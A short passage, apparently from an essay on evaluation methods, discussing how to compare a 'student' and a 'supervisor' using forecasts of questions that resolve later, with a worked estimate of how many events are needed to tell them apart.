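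Some questions won't have an answer until later, such as the result of a planned experiment or next year's inflation rate. If the student and the supervisor both record their answers beforehand, neither can have learned the result in training. The main drawback is the wait, and chance also makes the comparison noisy. Suppose the true probability of each event is 60%, the student always says 60% and the supervisor always says 50%. Under squared error, an 80% chance of detecting that the student is better would require about 750 independent events. Questions that resolve within a year or two may also be easier than those that take decades. Some questions, such as whether a policy was wise, may never have a result that everyone accepts.
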